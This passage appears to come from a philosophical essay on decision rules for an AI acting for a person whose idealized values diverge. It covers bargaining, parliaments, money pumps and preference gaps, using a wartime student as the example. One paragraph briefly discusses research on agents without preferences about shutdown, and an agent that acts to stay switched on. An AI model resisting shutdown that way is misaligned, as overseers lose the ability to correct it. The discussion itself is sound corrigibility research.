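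Nash proved that maximising the product of the parties' gains is the only rule that meets four conditions. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant set these out in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, which defends bargaining. Changing the zero or unit of anyone's utility function must not change the deal. No available option may be better than the deal for one party and at least as good for the other. Parties in identical positions must gain equally. Removing an option that wasn't chosen must not change the deal.

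The radio and doctor example shows how the proof works. Dividing all the gains by 4 makes doing both worth (1, 1), the radio alone (1.25, −0.25) and the doctor alone (−0.25, 1.25), so no option's gains add up to more than 2. Suppose the AI could offer any pair of gains adding up to 2 or less. This larger menu is symmetric between the two extrapolations, so they must gain equally, and since no possible gain may be wasted, they must get (1, 1). Removing the imaginary options must leave that choice unchanged. The same steps work for any menu that includes lotteries, once the gains are rescaled so that the option with the highest product is worth (1, 1). No option's gains can then add up to more than 2, because otherwise mixing a small chance of that option with (1, 1) would give a higher product.

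The extrapolations may not be equally plausible. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a weighted version for a person who doesn't know which moral theory is true. The theories take the place of the bargainers, and each theory's gain is raised to the power of the person's credence in it. With weight w on the war-first extrapolation, the AI maximizes

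(u₁(a) − u₁(d))^w · (u₂(a) − u₂(d))^(1 − w)

Splitting one extrapolation into two identical copies makes no difference, because the copies' exponents add up to the original's. For the student, the AI does both things at any weight between 1/6 and 5/6. If the extrapolation that favors hiding the radio has weight 0.9, the AI hides the radio for certain and hires the doctor with probability 0.68, which is worth 4.32 to that extrapolation and 2.4 to the mother-first one. If the AI maximized a weighted total on the same scale, it would only hide the radio, and the mother-first student would be worse off than if the AI had left him alone.

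### A parliament of extrapolations

Nick Bostrom (2009) had already proposed something similar in *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post written while he was working on the problem with Toby Ord. In his parliamentary model, each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain over various issues and then vote, and you do what the parliament decides. Someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism would live mostly for themselves, but might give part of their income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would trade away everything else to get it.

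Bostrom also has the delegates believe that an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning, although the option with the most votes always wins. Otherwise, 51% of the delegates could ignore the other 49%. Because delegates who hold this belief see every opposing vote as a risk, they have reason to make concessions even to a small party.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop the idea and illustrate it with Kira, who is choosing her dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare counts, 30% that pigs count but clams don't, 10% that all animals count, and 20% that eating pork is always wrong. She has 50% credence that the linguine with clams is permissible, which is more than she has for the pork pie or the lentil curry. But Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it,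 though they admit that the example isn't detailed enough to prove this. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the model exact by dropping the vote and keeping only the bargaining.

When the parliament is used for one person, each delegate represents one of his extrapolations. The delegate has that extrapolation's utility function and the AI's beliefs about the facts, but no interests of its own, such as wanting its version of the student to come into existence. Extrapolations get seats in proportion to their plausibility weights. If half of the student's simulated reflections end with the war first, the war-first delegates get 50 of 100 seats. Like the weights, the seats only make sense within one idealization procedure, but a rough allocation will often do. If doing nothing is the disagreement point, the parliament chooses both the radio and the doctor unless one side has fewer than a sixth of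 the seats.

With 50 seats each and no deal, each side would vote for its favourite. That gives an even chance of the radio alone or the doctor alone, which is worth 2 to each side. Doing both is worth 4 to each, so all the delegates vote for it.

The parliament could also let a strong preference outweigh a more common weak one, which Yudkowsky wanted in 2004 without giving a mechanism. Arbital uses it this way, letting a small group that cares a great deal about one decision use most of its limited influence there. What the group gives up elsewhere shows how strong its preference is, so nobody has to compare utility functions. The war-first delegates care five times as much about the radio as about the doctor, and that ratio stays the same on any scale.

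### What happens if there is no deal

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the bargaining among theories as a metaphor, and they don't think there's an obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. They consider several disagreement points, including doing nothing. Another is the *random dictator*, in which a lottery picks one theory to decide alone, and each theory's chance equals its credence. A third is the "anti-utopia point", which gives each theory the lowest score it would get from any available option.

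The choice matters most when the seats are uneven. Suppose the war-first extrapolation has 90 seats and the mother-first one has 10. The weighted product gives these results:

| Disagreement point | Its value to each side | Result for war-first | Result for mother-first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doing nothing | 0 and 0 | 4.32 | 2.4 |
| Anti-utopia | −1 and −1 | 4.4 | 2 |
| Random dictator | 4.4 and −0.4 | 4.83 | −0.16 |

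With a random dictator, the mother-first delegates accept a deal that is worse for them than if the AI did nothing, because no deal would be worse still. (The seats count twice in that row, once in the lottery and once in the exponents. With an unweighted product, which Kaczmarek and colleagues use, mother-first gets 0.8, but it falls below 0 again at 99 seats to 1.)

So bargaining goes beyond "act where all agree" only with some disagreement points. If the disagreement point is doing nothing, every option that survives the second step is at least as good as doing nothing on every extrapolation. The product then only ranks options on which the extrapolations already agree. If the disagreement point is a random dictator, the AI can do things to the student that are worse than doing nothing on one of his extrapolations.

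Doing nothing is also a less arbitrary choice for extrapolations than for moral theories, because there is a fact about what will happen to the student if the AI doesn't act. It still has the weakness we saw earlier, when the AI had already booked the student's passage to Britain and doing nothing meant letting him sail.

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a different starting point for decisions about money and other divisible resources. Each theory is allotted a share of the person's resources in proportion to their credence in it, and that share is spent as the theory recommends unless a deal is better on both theories. Jane, who is giving away her savings, has equal credence in a theory on which it is good to create happy people and one on which creating people is wrong. Without a deal, half her money funds fertility treatment and half funds contraception, and the two cancel out. On each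 theory, a donation to its own cause is worth 10, a donation to the opposite cause −10 and a donation to malaria nets 3. The product of the two theories' gains over having no deal is highest when she gives everything to malaria nets. The student's evenings could be divided in the same way, half for the resistance and half at his mother's bedside, until the AI found an arrangement that was better on both extrapolations.

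Human bargainers can also change the disagreement point by making threats. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor considers players who each choose a fallback strategy, and the two strategies together determine what happens without a deal. This rewards a player for choosing a fallback that hurts the other player. An AI can rule out such threats among extrapolations by fixing the disagreement point itself, but this doesn't rule out an extrapolation that sincerely wants something terrible.

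### A one per cent minority

Thomas Cederborg objected to the parliament on these grounds in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. He was writing about a parliament of all humankind, which Arbital had suggested for CEV. In his thought experiment, a tiny number of fanatics believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. Since the delegates think a lottery will decide the vote, the fanatics' delegates really would vote for that punishment, for the sake of its small chance of winning. The other delegates can stop them only by offering to vote for a lesser punishment, which could still be horrific.

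Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to the Arbital entry in 2023. Suppose that 1% of people would create Hell for everyone else, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, compared with nothing. For anyone in the other 99%, the random dictator is then worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

which is worse than nothing. They would rather give the whole future to the 1% than risk the lottery. Yudkowsky calls this a more than sufficient reason not to start from a random dictator, and adds that anyone who can't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

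One person's extrapolations could also include a fanatic, though this is less obvious. Suppose the student blames himself for a comrade's arrest. In 99 of 100 simulated reflections, he forgives himself. In the other, he decides that he must atone, ideally by giving himself up to the police.

| Outcome | He forgives himself (99%) | He must atone (1%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A good life | 1 | 0 |
| A life of self-denial | 0 | 0.5 |
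| Giving himself up | −100 | 1 |

The first column uses Yudkowsky's numbers, so the forgiving extrapolation's expected value without a deal is again −0.01. All 100 delegates would rather he lived a life of self-denial than face the lottery.

That is the most the atoning delegate could ask for, and how much of it he gets depends on the bargaining rule. The weighted product gives the student a 3% chance of self-denial and otherwise a good life, while the unweighted product raises the chance of self-denial to 51%. If giving himself up were about 9,800 times as bad as a good life is good, even the weighted product would make self-denial certain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general result that a theory with very little credence can completely determine the outcome if the disagreement point is bad enough according to the theory with nearly all the credence.

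Defenders of bargaining often say that it resists fanaticism, in which tiny probabilities of enormous stakes dominate a decision. Kaczmarek and colleagues show that multiplying one theory's scores by ten leaves the deal unchanged, so a theory can't gain influence just by having large numbers. This doesn't help here, because the atoning extrapolation gets its power from the −100 in the *other* column. That number measures how much the forgiving student dreads the police compared with how much he enjoys a good life, and rescaling doesn't change the comparison.

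If the disagreement point is doing nothing, the −100 drops out, but the atoning extrapolation gains a veto. Suppose the student's present life scores 0.3 if he forgives himself and 0.25 if he must atone. A good life scores 0 on the atoning extrapolation, so the AI can't just give it to him. The atoning delegate will refuse any deal without at least an even chance of self-denial. Maximizing the weighted product then gives the forgiving student about 0.5, when he could have had 1. The atoning extrapolation's 1% weight makes almost no difference, because every delegate has to do at least as well as in the default.

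Cederborg doesn't think the parliament can drop the pretend lottery, since any narrow majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else. He would instead ignore a preference about Steve unless it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of counting it. This rule makes sense for a crowd, where most people's wishes about Steve aren't Steve's. With one person, every extrapolation's preferences are about the same man. The wish to atone isn't concern for the student's well-being, so it would count only if he approved, and his extrapolations disagree about whether he would. The AI would have to fall back on what the student thinks now.

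### Bargaining between people who don't exist

When two people make a deal, both agree to it and both are better off. The student will have only one life, and nobody in it receives +4 twice. So why should an AI care what deal his possible selves would make?

If his values are unknown, doing both things is a form of insurance. It is worth 4 to him whichever extrapolation is right, where the radio alone could turn out to be worth 5 or −1. But there is already a theory of insurance that doesn't need bargaining, which is to maximize expected value. The weighted product is the same as maximizing

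w·log(u₁(a) − u₁(d)) + (1 − w)·log(u₂(a) − u₂(d))

and the logarithm makes it cautious about which extrapolation is right. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that it isn't cautious about anything else, because each u is already an average over the ordinary risks. They imagine James, who can't decide whether to give his money to the poor or to animals. The product tells him to split it. But it is equally happy for him to send all of it to one cause on the toss of a suitably weighted coin, and they doubt that people who like splitting their donations would be.

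If the student's values are indeterminate, a better reason to do both is that he would accept the radio and the doctor together in place of nothing, wherever his reflection led. This reason doesn't depend on bargaining, and it also supported finding him resistance work near home. Bargaining matters only when several packages pass this test. Kaczmarek and colleagues like that the product ranks gains of 4 and 4 above gains of 2 and 6. That would be attractive if the gains went to two people, but when they go to two versions of one man, it's hard to say who would be treated unfairly by getting 2.

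Because the product takes no account of ordinary risk, the choice among the student's original options also changes. Measured from the default's 0.3, the old resistance job (0.4 on both extrapolations) has a product of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and a fair coin toss between Britain and the village (0.5 on both) has a product of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Nash's rule therefore selects the toss.

Some people don't want an AI to settle such things by lottery. Newberry and Ord let the delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide, then take the option with the most votes. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a similar fix, in which the person does whatever the lottery was most likely to select. But if 51% of the seats put the war first, the AI would then send the student to Britain every time. The mother-first delegates agreed to a coin toss because it gave them a good chance of the village. Since the AI never holds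 the toss, their agreement no longer justifies the action.

### How much to put in one package

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's main complaint is that the result of the bargaining depends on how we divide up the decisions. In their example, Jenny can kill one person or let two die, and can give a million dollars to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. She is evenly torn between utilitarianism, on which the donation matters much more, and common-sense morality, on which the killing matters much more. If she bargains over each choice separately, she should toss a coin for each, but if she bargains over both together, she should let the two die, as common-sense morality recommends, and fund the work on extinction, as utilitarianism recommends.

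The student's case has the same structure. With a random dictator or the anti-utopia point, bargaining separately means tossing one coin for the radio and another for the doctor, which is worth 2 on each extrapolation, half of what the package is worth. With doing nothing as the starting point, the student gets neither. A weighted total avoids this problem as long as the issues are independent, because the sum is the same whether the issues are settled separately or together.

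In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged the bargaining approach inferior to at least one version of the weighted total. In the version they published in 2024, they concluded only that the bargaining approach is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

Newberry and Ord face the same difficulty with the parliament. If it meets for each small decision, it can make a series of choices that is worse by every theory's standards than some other series. If it meets once to settle a whole life, it avoids this problem, but nobody could work out what it would decide. They suggest using common sense about when to convene it.

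Kaczmarek and colleagues propose *decisionism*, the principle that a person's options are the plans they can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both of her choices at once, so she should. No human can settle the rest of their life in one decision, so nobody has to. This limit is reasonable for people but would be very weak for a powerful AI, which might be able to decide on a plan for the student's next forty years. Such a plan would have room for thousands of trades. It could include nearly anything and still be one that both extrapolations preferred to doing nothing, as long as something else in the plan made up for it. Agreement on the whole plan would therefore put hardly any limit on what the AI did to him on a given day.

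A large package also works only if the AI can deliver all of it. If the AI hides the radio in March and the doctor is arrested in April, the student who puts his mother first has lost 1 and gained nothing.

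## A series of trades: agreement over time

An AI that looks after the student for months will make many choices. Each choice can pass the AI's rule even though the series leaves him worse off on every extrapolation. Suppose the AI holds papers for Britain and some money. On Monday someone offers the lease on the village house in exchange for both. On Tuesday someone else offers papers for Britain, but no money, in exchange for the lease.

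| Option | He puts the war first | He puts his mother first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A+: Britain with the purse | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| A: Britain | 1 | 0 |
| B: the village | 0 | 1 |

Maximality permits both swaps. A+ doesn't dominate B, because B scores higher in the second column, and B doesn't dominate A, because A scores higher in the first. By Tuesday evening the AI may have swapped A+ for A, so that the student has lost the purse with nothing gained in return.

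E-admissibility permits the same swaps, since it agrees with maximality whenever there are only two options. If the extrapolations are averaged with weight w on the war, A+ scores 0.1 + w and B scores 1 − w, so Monday's swap needs a weight of at most 0.45, while Tuesday's needs at least 0.5. An AI that kept one weight could make at most one of the swaps, but E-admissibility lets it use a different weight each day.

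Philosophers call a series of trades like this a *money pump*. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) introduces the idea with a new professor who prefers contract C to A, B to C and A to B. A dean charges him $20 for each exchange until he is back at A and $60 poorer. The professor's preferences are circular, like the pizza eater's. The student's extrapolations are not circular, and his AI loses the purse because neither Britain nor the village is better on both extrapolations.

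In Gustafsson's terms, A is a *souring* of A+, meaning it is certainly worse in one respect and otherwise the same. The student's case is Gustafsson's Single-Souring Money Pump. He points out that a trader can't rely on it to make money, because the AI may instead keep the lease on Tuesday, and then the trader has only exchanged one thing for another. But the student has little protection if the rule permits the AI to throw the purse away.

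### Moving only to a unanimous improvement

An AI that gives up its current option only for one that dominates it will refuse Monday's offer and keep A+. No series of offers can lead this AI to an option dominated by one it held or declined earlier.

To prove this, let h₀, h₁, …, hₙ be the options that it holds in turn. Each scores higher than the one before under every function u in the admissible set, so

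u(hₙ) ≥ u(h_k) for every u and every k

and nothing it held dominates hₙ. Now suppose that it declined some option x while holding h_k, and that x dominates hₙ. Then u(x) > u(hₙ) ≥ u(h_k) for every u. So x already dominated h_k when someone offered it, and the AI would not have kept h_k. If it declined x because it took another improvement at the same moment, it chose one that x didn't dominate, and the same argument works from there.

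The proof assumes that scores do not change. If the AI accepts a passage to Britain and then learns that the boat leaks, it may well have something worse than what it gave up. Changes in the admissible set matter less. Adding an extrapolation does not affect the result, because the original extrapolations still rank the final option at least as high as every earlier one. Removing an extrapolation can invalidate the part about declined options. If only the pacifist extrapolation opposed the resistance job, and the AI later decides that the student could never become a pacifist, it will regret having declined the job.

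### What the cautious rule costs

The AI's final position depends on where it began. If it starts with A and someone offers B and then A+, it ends with A+. If it starts with B, it stays in the village and refuses A+, because A+ scores 0.1 where B scores 1. The order of the offers matters too. The courier job and the old resistance job each dominate doing nothing, but neither dominates the other. If the AI starts out doing nothing, it takes whichever job comes first and then refuses the other.

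Whoever controls the offers can therefore steer the student towards one job or the other, but can never leave him worse off than he started. How bad this is depends on why he has two extrapolations. If his values are indeterminate, no fact about him makes the courier job the wrong one. If his values are determinate but unknown, the AI may be leaving him in the village when he would much rather be in Britain, so it has a reason to find out which extrapolation is right.

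Under this rule, the AI also refuses gains that arrive in pieces, such as the radio in one month and the doctor in the next. The same thing can happen with a chain of swaps. Suppose the AI holds A and nobody will give A+ for it, but a landlord will give the lease for A and a smuggler will give A+ for the lease. The two swaps would earn the student a purse, but the AI refuses the first. This doesn't contradict the proof, because nobody offered A+ for A.

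Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences can never force it into a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The cautious AI easily meets the first, weaker standard, but its refusal to deal with the landlord shows that it isn't opportunistic.

### Judging whole plans

One fix is to compare complete plans instead of single trades. If the AI knows on Monday what trade it will be offered on Tuesday, it has three plans: keep A+, swap once and end with B, or swap twice and end with A. Keeping A+ dominates swapping twice, so an AI that follows maximality would choose either to keep A+ or to swap once, and then stick to that plan.

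The cautious rule can also apply to plans, in which case the AI departs from the default only for a plan that dominates doing nothing. It still keeps A+ on Monday, but it also takes the radio and the doctor together, and it goes through the landlord to reach the smuggler.

Going through the landlord depends on the smuggler turning up. If he comes with probability q, and the AI is left with the lease if he doesn't, the plan is worth 1.1q to the student who puts the war first, compared with 1 now. Both extrapolations favour the plan only if the smuggler is more than about 91% likely to come. At 80% the AI should stay where it is, and even a designer who wanted it to be opportunistic would have no grounds to object, because the gain is no longer certain.

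Planning helps less when an offer is unexpected. An AI that follows maximality and didn't expect Tuesday's offer may reasonably have swapped A+ for the lease, B, on Monday. On Tuesday the only plans left are to keep B or to take A, and neither dominates the other. To avoid ending up with A after giving up A+, the AI has to remember Monday's trade.

### Remembering what it turned down

Elliott Thornley suggests this kind of memory in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). An agent can refuse any option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The AI gave up A+ on Monday, so it can't take A on Tuesday and keeps the lease.

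Petersen combines the memory with planning in a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent may follow a plan if

(a) the plan is maximal among those still open, and
(b) no other acceptable plan that was open earlier is strictly better.

Petersen uses a slightly stricter notion of maximality than usual, which also removes options that tie with a dominated one. For a set of utility functions this makes no difference, because an option that ties with a dominated option under every function is dominated too. Condition (b) works as a tie-breaker and never requires the agent to take an option while preferring another that is still available.

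Petersen proves that if an agent using this rule knows what choices lie ahead, it never ends up with a plan that another available plan dominated. The result extends to uncertain events as long as their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do after them. To remove that restriction, Petersen uses backward induction, in which the agent works out what it would do at the last choice and reasons back from there. Backward induction with ordinary maximality doesn't guarantee the result, because it compares options only locally and doesn't take into account better plans that were available earlier.

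Even with a perfect memory, the AI may swap A+ for B on Monday. The student who puts the war first then falls from 1.1 to 0, and the rule stops the AI from returning him to A, which is worth 1 to him. So the memory protects him against a loss on both extrapolations, but it can prevent the AI from undoing a large loss on one of them. The AI that waits for unanimous improvements never makes Monday's swap, so it needs no memory.

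### Paying not to know

Gamma-maximin has a different problem, sequential incoherence. Teddy Seidenfeld showed that the choices it recommends along the way can differ from the plan it recommends at the outset.

Suppose the student in the sealed-envelope example has the left-hand envelope, without the banknote, and can exchange it at any time for the old resistance job, which scores 0.4 on both extrapolations. While the envelope is sealed, it is worth 0.5 on both, so an AI using Gamma-maximin keeps it. Once the student opens it, he has either Britain, which scores (1, 0), or the village, which scores (0, 1). The lowest score is 0 in either case, so the AI exchanges what he has for the job. He ends up with 0.4 on both extrapolations, although leaving the envelope alone was worth 0.5.

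If the AI foresees this, it will give up some value to keep the envelope shut, choosing another job worth 0.45 on both extrapolations over a free look at the contents. Troffaes's imaginary opponent, who picks the extrapolation that hurts the student most, helps explain why. The opponent has to pick without knowing the contents while the envelope is sealed, but can look first once it is open, which makes the game harder.

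E-admissibility permits the AI to exchange the contents in both cases but doesn't require it to. An AI that trades only for a unanimous improvement keeps the envelope and then keeps what it finds inside, because the job isn't better than Britain on both extrapolations, nor better than the village on both.

Foresight can help an AI that uses Gamma-maximin. If it judged Elga's two bets one by one, it would refuse both. If it looks ahead, it sees that after accepting the first bet it would accept the second to make the profit certain, so it accepts both. Elga (2012) returned to how this kind of rule handles a sequence of bets in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*.

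### Is it rational to care about Monday?

The obvious objection to having an AI remember past options is that they are no longer available. Suppose two AIs each hold a lease on the same kind of house, for students with the same extrapolations, and each is offered papers for Britain. One AI has always had its lease, and the other gave up A+ for it yesterday. Thornley's policy lets the first take the papers and forbids the second from taking them, although their students' prospects are identical.

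Elga raises this difficulty for imprecise probabilities. One could try to repair it by requiring someone who refused the first bet to accept the second. But a person who cares only about money faces the same second bet whatever they did about the first, so Elga sees no reason why the earlier refusal should matter. Defenders of imprecise probabilities reply that this asks too much of a rational agent.

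Gustafsson turns the objection into an argument that rational preferences have no gaps. He relies on *Decision-Tree Separability*, the principle that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. On Tuesday the AI can no longer get A+, so having given it up doesn't affect whether taking A is rational. If taking A on Tuesday isn't irrational, but giving up A+ and then taking A is, the mistake must be Monday's swap. Gustafsson adds that whether Monday's choice was rational can't depend on what the AI does later. On his view, then, the AI should have refused the swap even if it would have kept the lease.

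This precaution, which closely resembles the cautious rule, blocks the two-day pump. But Gustafsson designs another pump that works *because* the agent takes precautions. Suppose the AI holds A+ and will get up to four offers for it, and accepting any of them ends the series.

| Offer | He puts the war first | He puts his mother first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1: Britain without the purse (A) | 1 | 0 |
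| 2: Britain with a debt | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 3: the village (B) | 0 | 1 |
| 4: the village with a debt | −0.1 | 0.9 |

We can work backwards. At the fourth offer, neither A+ nor the village with a debt is better on both extrapolations, so the AI might take either. At the third, going on could therefore leave it with the village and a debt, which is worse than the village alone, and could not get it anything better. It takes the village as a precaution. At the second offer, the AI is therefore choosing between Britain with a debt and the village, and might take either. So at the first offer, going on could lead to Britain with a debt, which is worse than A, and to nothing better than A. It takes A as a precaution, and so pays a purse for something it could have kept by saying no four times.

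Many people would say the AI should refuse all four offers. An AI that waits for a unanimous improvement does refuse them, because none of the offers dominates A+. Gustafsson considers a similar policy, the *Conservative Approach*, in which an agent follows its plan as long as it doesn't prefer to deviate. He grants that his argument fails if rationality requires this, but he can't see why it would. The only reason to plan against the village with a debt was that the village without one was better, and by the fourth offer that village is no longer available.

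For related reasons, he rejects other ways of sticking to a plan. He thinks it is irrational to choose against your own preference, or to care for its own sake about whether you have been money-pumped. If you escape the money pump by changing your preferences, you have conceded that the old ones were faulty.

Gustafsson's argument is stronger against a rule that relies on memory than against the cautious rule. What the AI turned down on Monday is only a fact about the past, whereas what it holds now determines what will happen to the student if it does nothing. The cautious AI needs no record of earlier offers, so two such AIs with the same holdings and the same offers always choose alike. Gustafsson could still ask why the AI should favor the option it already holds when that option is no better than the alternative. The answer has to come from the reasons for having a default, since the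 student's extrapolations don't provide one.

Judging whether a single choice is rational also differs from designing a policy. Gustafsson thinks preferences are irrational if they would cause trouble in even one possible situation, however unlikely. A designer can instead ask which policy will serve the student best in the situations an AI is likely to meet. A memory that sometimes restricts the AI's choices for no present reason may be worth having, just as a person may keep a rule against reopening decisions.

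### Do the gaps survive repeated choice?

Thornley accepts that money-pump arguments can be valid but says they are not theorems about what agents must be like. They need substantive assumptions, and he thinks one of these, Separability, is probably false. He also distinguishes the claim that rational agents satisfy some axiom from the claim that advanced AI systems will.

Thornley needs preference gaps because he wants to build an AI that has no preference about when people shut it down, and so won't give anything up to influence the timing. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that an agent with such gaps would follow dominated strategies, and Petersen wrote his theorems in reply. The remaining worry is that an agent might avoid dominated strategies by filling in its gaps. Petersen calls this *trammelling*, meaning that repeated choices shrink the set of options the agent may take.

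Petersen argues that if the agent knows its possible future choices, the set of options it can't compare doesn't shrink, because it picks a plan arbitrarily at the start and then carries it out. He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off, we can predict which it will reach, but this doesn't mean it preferred that one.

Surprises can cause some trammelling. The AI that gave up A+ for the lease and is then unexpectedly offered A has to refuse it, although A and the lease are incomparable. Petersen proves that this effect is limited. If the options fall into classes such that two options are comparable exactly when they are in the same class, then the agent's choice stays arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes, however many surprises there are.

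This limit doesn't apply to the student, because his options don't sort into classes. The courier job and the resistance job are each comparable with doing nothing, but not with each other. Another of Petersen's results does apply. When no new uncertain events are involved, the choice stays open between options that are incomparable with each other and that no other option dominates.

In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that planning moves the trammelling to the start, because the agent picks one plan among several and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences. Petersen replies that an agent which picks B from A, A+ and B might pick A+ if it faced the same menu again, so B isn't its preference. Wentworth answers that what the agent does matters for shutdown, not what it might have done.

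The student has reason to side with Wentworth here. If an AI arbitrarily picks the village on the first day and turns down every later offer of Britain, it doesn't help him that it could have picked Britain. The cautious rule avoids this particular arbitrariness because the AI starts from what he already has. Another commenter described an agent like this, which breaks ties using its starting state, so it ends with A+ if it began with A and with B if it began with B. The commenter considered this worrying for shutdown, since an agent that starts switched on would act to stay on. For the student, the same behaviour keeps the AI from moving him to a life that one of his extrapolations would reject.

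The dispute was still open in 2026. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) studies a family of arguments that includes the small-improvement test, which relies on the same pattern as A+, A and B. It finds that these arguments need not show any problem for rational choice, and suggests that they do so only if the underlying ranking is complete. In July 2026, Vasco Grilo reposted Elga's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum and endorsed its conclusion that probabilities should be sharp. Participants in the discussion again disagreed about whether someone may treat the same second bet differently because of what they did about the first.

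Both sides can accept that an agent with preference gaps can avoid dominated endings if it is allowed to give weight to a plan, a memory or a default, and that an agent that looks only at the options still ahead of it can't always avoid them. Some critics accept this and argue that it would be simpler to build an AI with complete preferences, which doesn't need a plan, memory or default to avoid dominated endings. For the student, a complete ranking would fix how much his mother's care counts against the war, and that would determine every later trade.

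## One eccentric extrapolation: which idealizations are admissible

An AI that leaves gaps in the student's ranking needs to know which extrapolations belong in the set, because a single bad addition can undo every agreement. Suppose the student catches pneumonia, and the AI can call a doctor, do nothing, or poison his soup. It has simulated many courses of reflection, and all of them rank these options the same way. The first two columns below represent those courses of reflection. Then someone admits one more extrapolation, which ranks the options in the opposite order.

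| Option | u₁: he puts the war first | u₂: he puts his mother first | v: the reverse of u₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call a doctor | 10 | 8 | −10 |
| Do nothing | 4 | 5 | −4 |
| Poison the soup | −1000 | −1000 | 1000 |

No option now ranks strictly above another in every extrapolation, whatever values u₁ assigns and however many harmonious extrapolations the set still contains. Since v(a) = −u₁(a) for every option a, v ranks a above b exactly when u₁ ranks b above a, so the two can't both put a strictly above b. The same holds for lotteries, because the expected value of v is always minus that of u₁.

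The AI that waits for a unanimous improvement now leaves the pneumonia untreated. Maximality permits all three options, including the poison. E-admissibility permits the doctor and the poison but forbids doing nothing, because it doesn't come first in any column. If averages count, doing nothing is permitted too, because an equal mixture of u₁ and v scores every option 0, so all three tie for first.

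An added extrapolation doesn't have to be perverse to prevent agreement. Suppose that years of meditation would leave the student wanting nothing, so that every option scores 0. This version of him never strictly prefers one option to another, so including it rules out strict agreement. The weaker rule, which requires one extrapolation in favour and none against, can still permit action when this version is included, but not when v is.

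### Larger sets agree on less

The cautious AI also lost an agreement when it added a pacifist version of the student, and the general fact behind both cases is easy to prove. Let U be a set of utility functions and V a larger set that contains all of U. If a dominates b on V, then

u(a) > u(b) for every u in V

and therefore for every u in U. So V supports no unanimous preference that U didn't already support. Now suppose that a is maximal on U. If some option dominated a on V, it would also dominate a on U, so a is maximal on V too. Enlarging the set can only remove unanimous preferences and add maximal options. E-admissible options also stay E-admissible, because the function that ranks them first is still in the set.

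Adding averages of extrapolations already in the set doesn't affect dominance, as we saw. But the uniqueness result of Dubra and colleagues implies that adding an extrapolation outside the closed cone of the existing ones always breaks their agreement about some pair of lotteries.

A bad extrapolation can thus stop a cautious AI from giving the student help he needs, or permit an AI that follows maximality to hurt him. A designer who is unsure about an extrapolation should therefore lean towards admitting it if the AI is cautious, since the worst result is usually inaction, and be much stricter if the AI follows maximality.

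### How often fifty versions agree

Even if no extrapolation in the set is eccentric, agreement can become unlikely as the set grows. If each extrapolation favours a given action with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all n favour it is 0.9ⁿ.

| Number of extrapolations | Chance that all favour the action |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | about 35% |
| 20 | about 12% |
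| 50 | about 0.5% |

For fifty independent versions to agree nine times out of ten, each would have to favour the action with a probability of about 99.8%.

But versions of one person are not independent, since they start from the same memories and attachments. Suppose that 80% of the actions the AI considers serve wishes the student would keep however he reflected, such as staying alive, and that every version favours these. Each version independently has a 50% chance of favouring any other action. A single version still favours 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of the actions, but all fifty now favour 80% of them. So when each version favours 90% of the actions, the AI may be able to do almost nothing or most of what it considers, depending on how much the versions' judgments overlap.

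Correlation can also make agreement rarer. If ten versions each object to a different tenth of the actions, each favours 90% of them, but no action has the support of all ten. To predict how much an AI will do, we need to know whether the versions object to the same things.

Correlation also affects how much evidence agreement provides. An AI could make fifty simulations agree by starting them all from the same book and the same conversation, but it would learn little more from them than from one. Agreement among fifty versions with very different starting points would be better evidence that the student's wish is robust.

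### A donor who can't choose

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen finds a similar problem in charitable giving in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019). He imagines a donor who wants only to do as much good as possible. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it saves a young child's life for about $4,500. The second charity looks clearly better.

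However, saving lives also changes the size of the population, and studies disagree about whether it grows or shrinks. The change could affect the environment, the pace of invention and, very slightly, the chance of human extinction. On one estimate that Mogensen cites, cutting that chance by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. So if the donor's set includes even one probability function on which the nets make extinction slightly more likely, that function may rank the wishes above the nets. Maximality then permits the donor to give to either charity.

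The donor's set contains probability functions and the student's contains utility functions, but the monotonicity is the same. Mogensen admits he can't prove that the donor's set has to be so wide. He appeals to intuition and thinks the burden of proof falls on people who deny it.

One proposal he discusses is that your spread of opinion should cover every chance that your evidence leaves open. The philosopher James Joyce gave a counterexample. Someone draws a coin at random from an urn in which every coin is matched by another with the opposite bias. Your coin could have any bias, yet you should be exactly 50% confident that it will land heads. Likewise, the set need not include a man who wants poison just because some course of reflection could turn the student into him. But the known mixture of coins in Joyce's urn justifies the 50%, and nobody knows of an equivalent mixture for ways of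 reflecting.

### The potted plant and the many Freds

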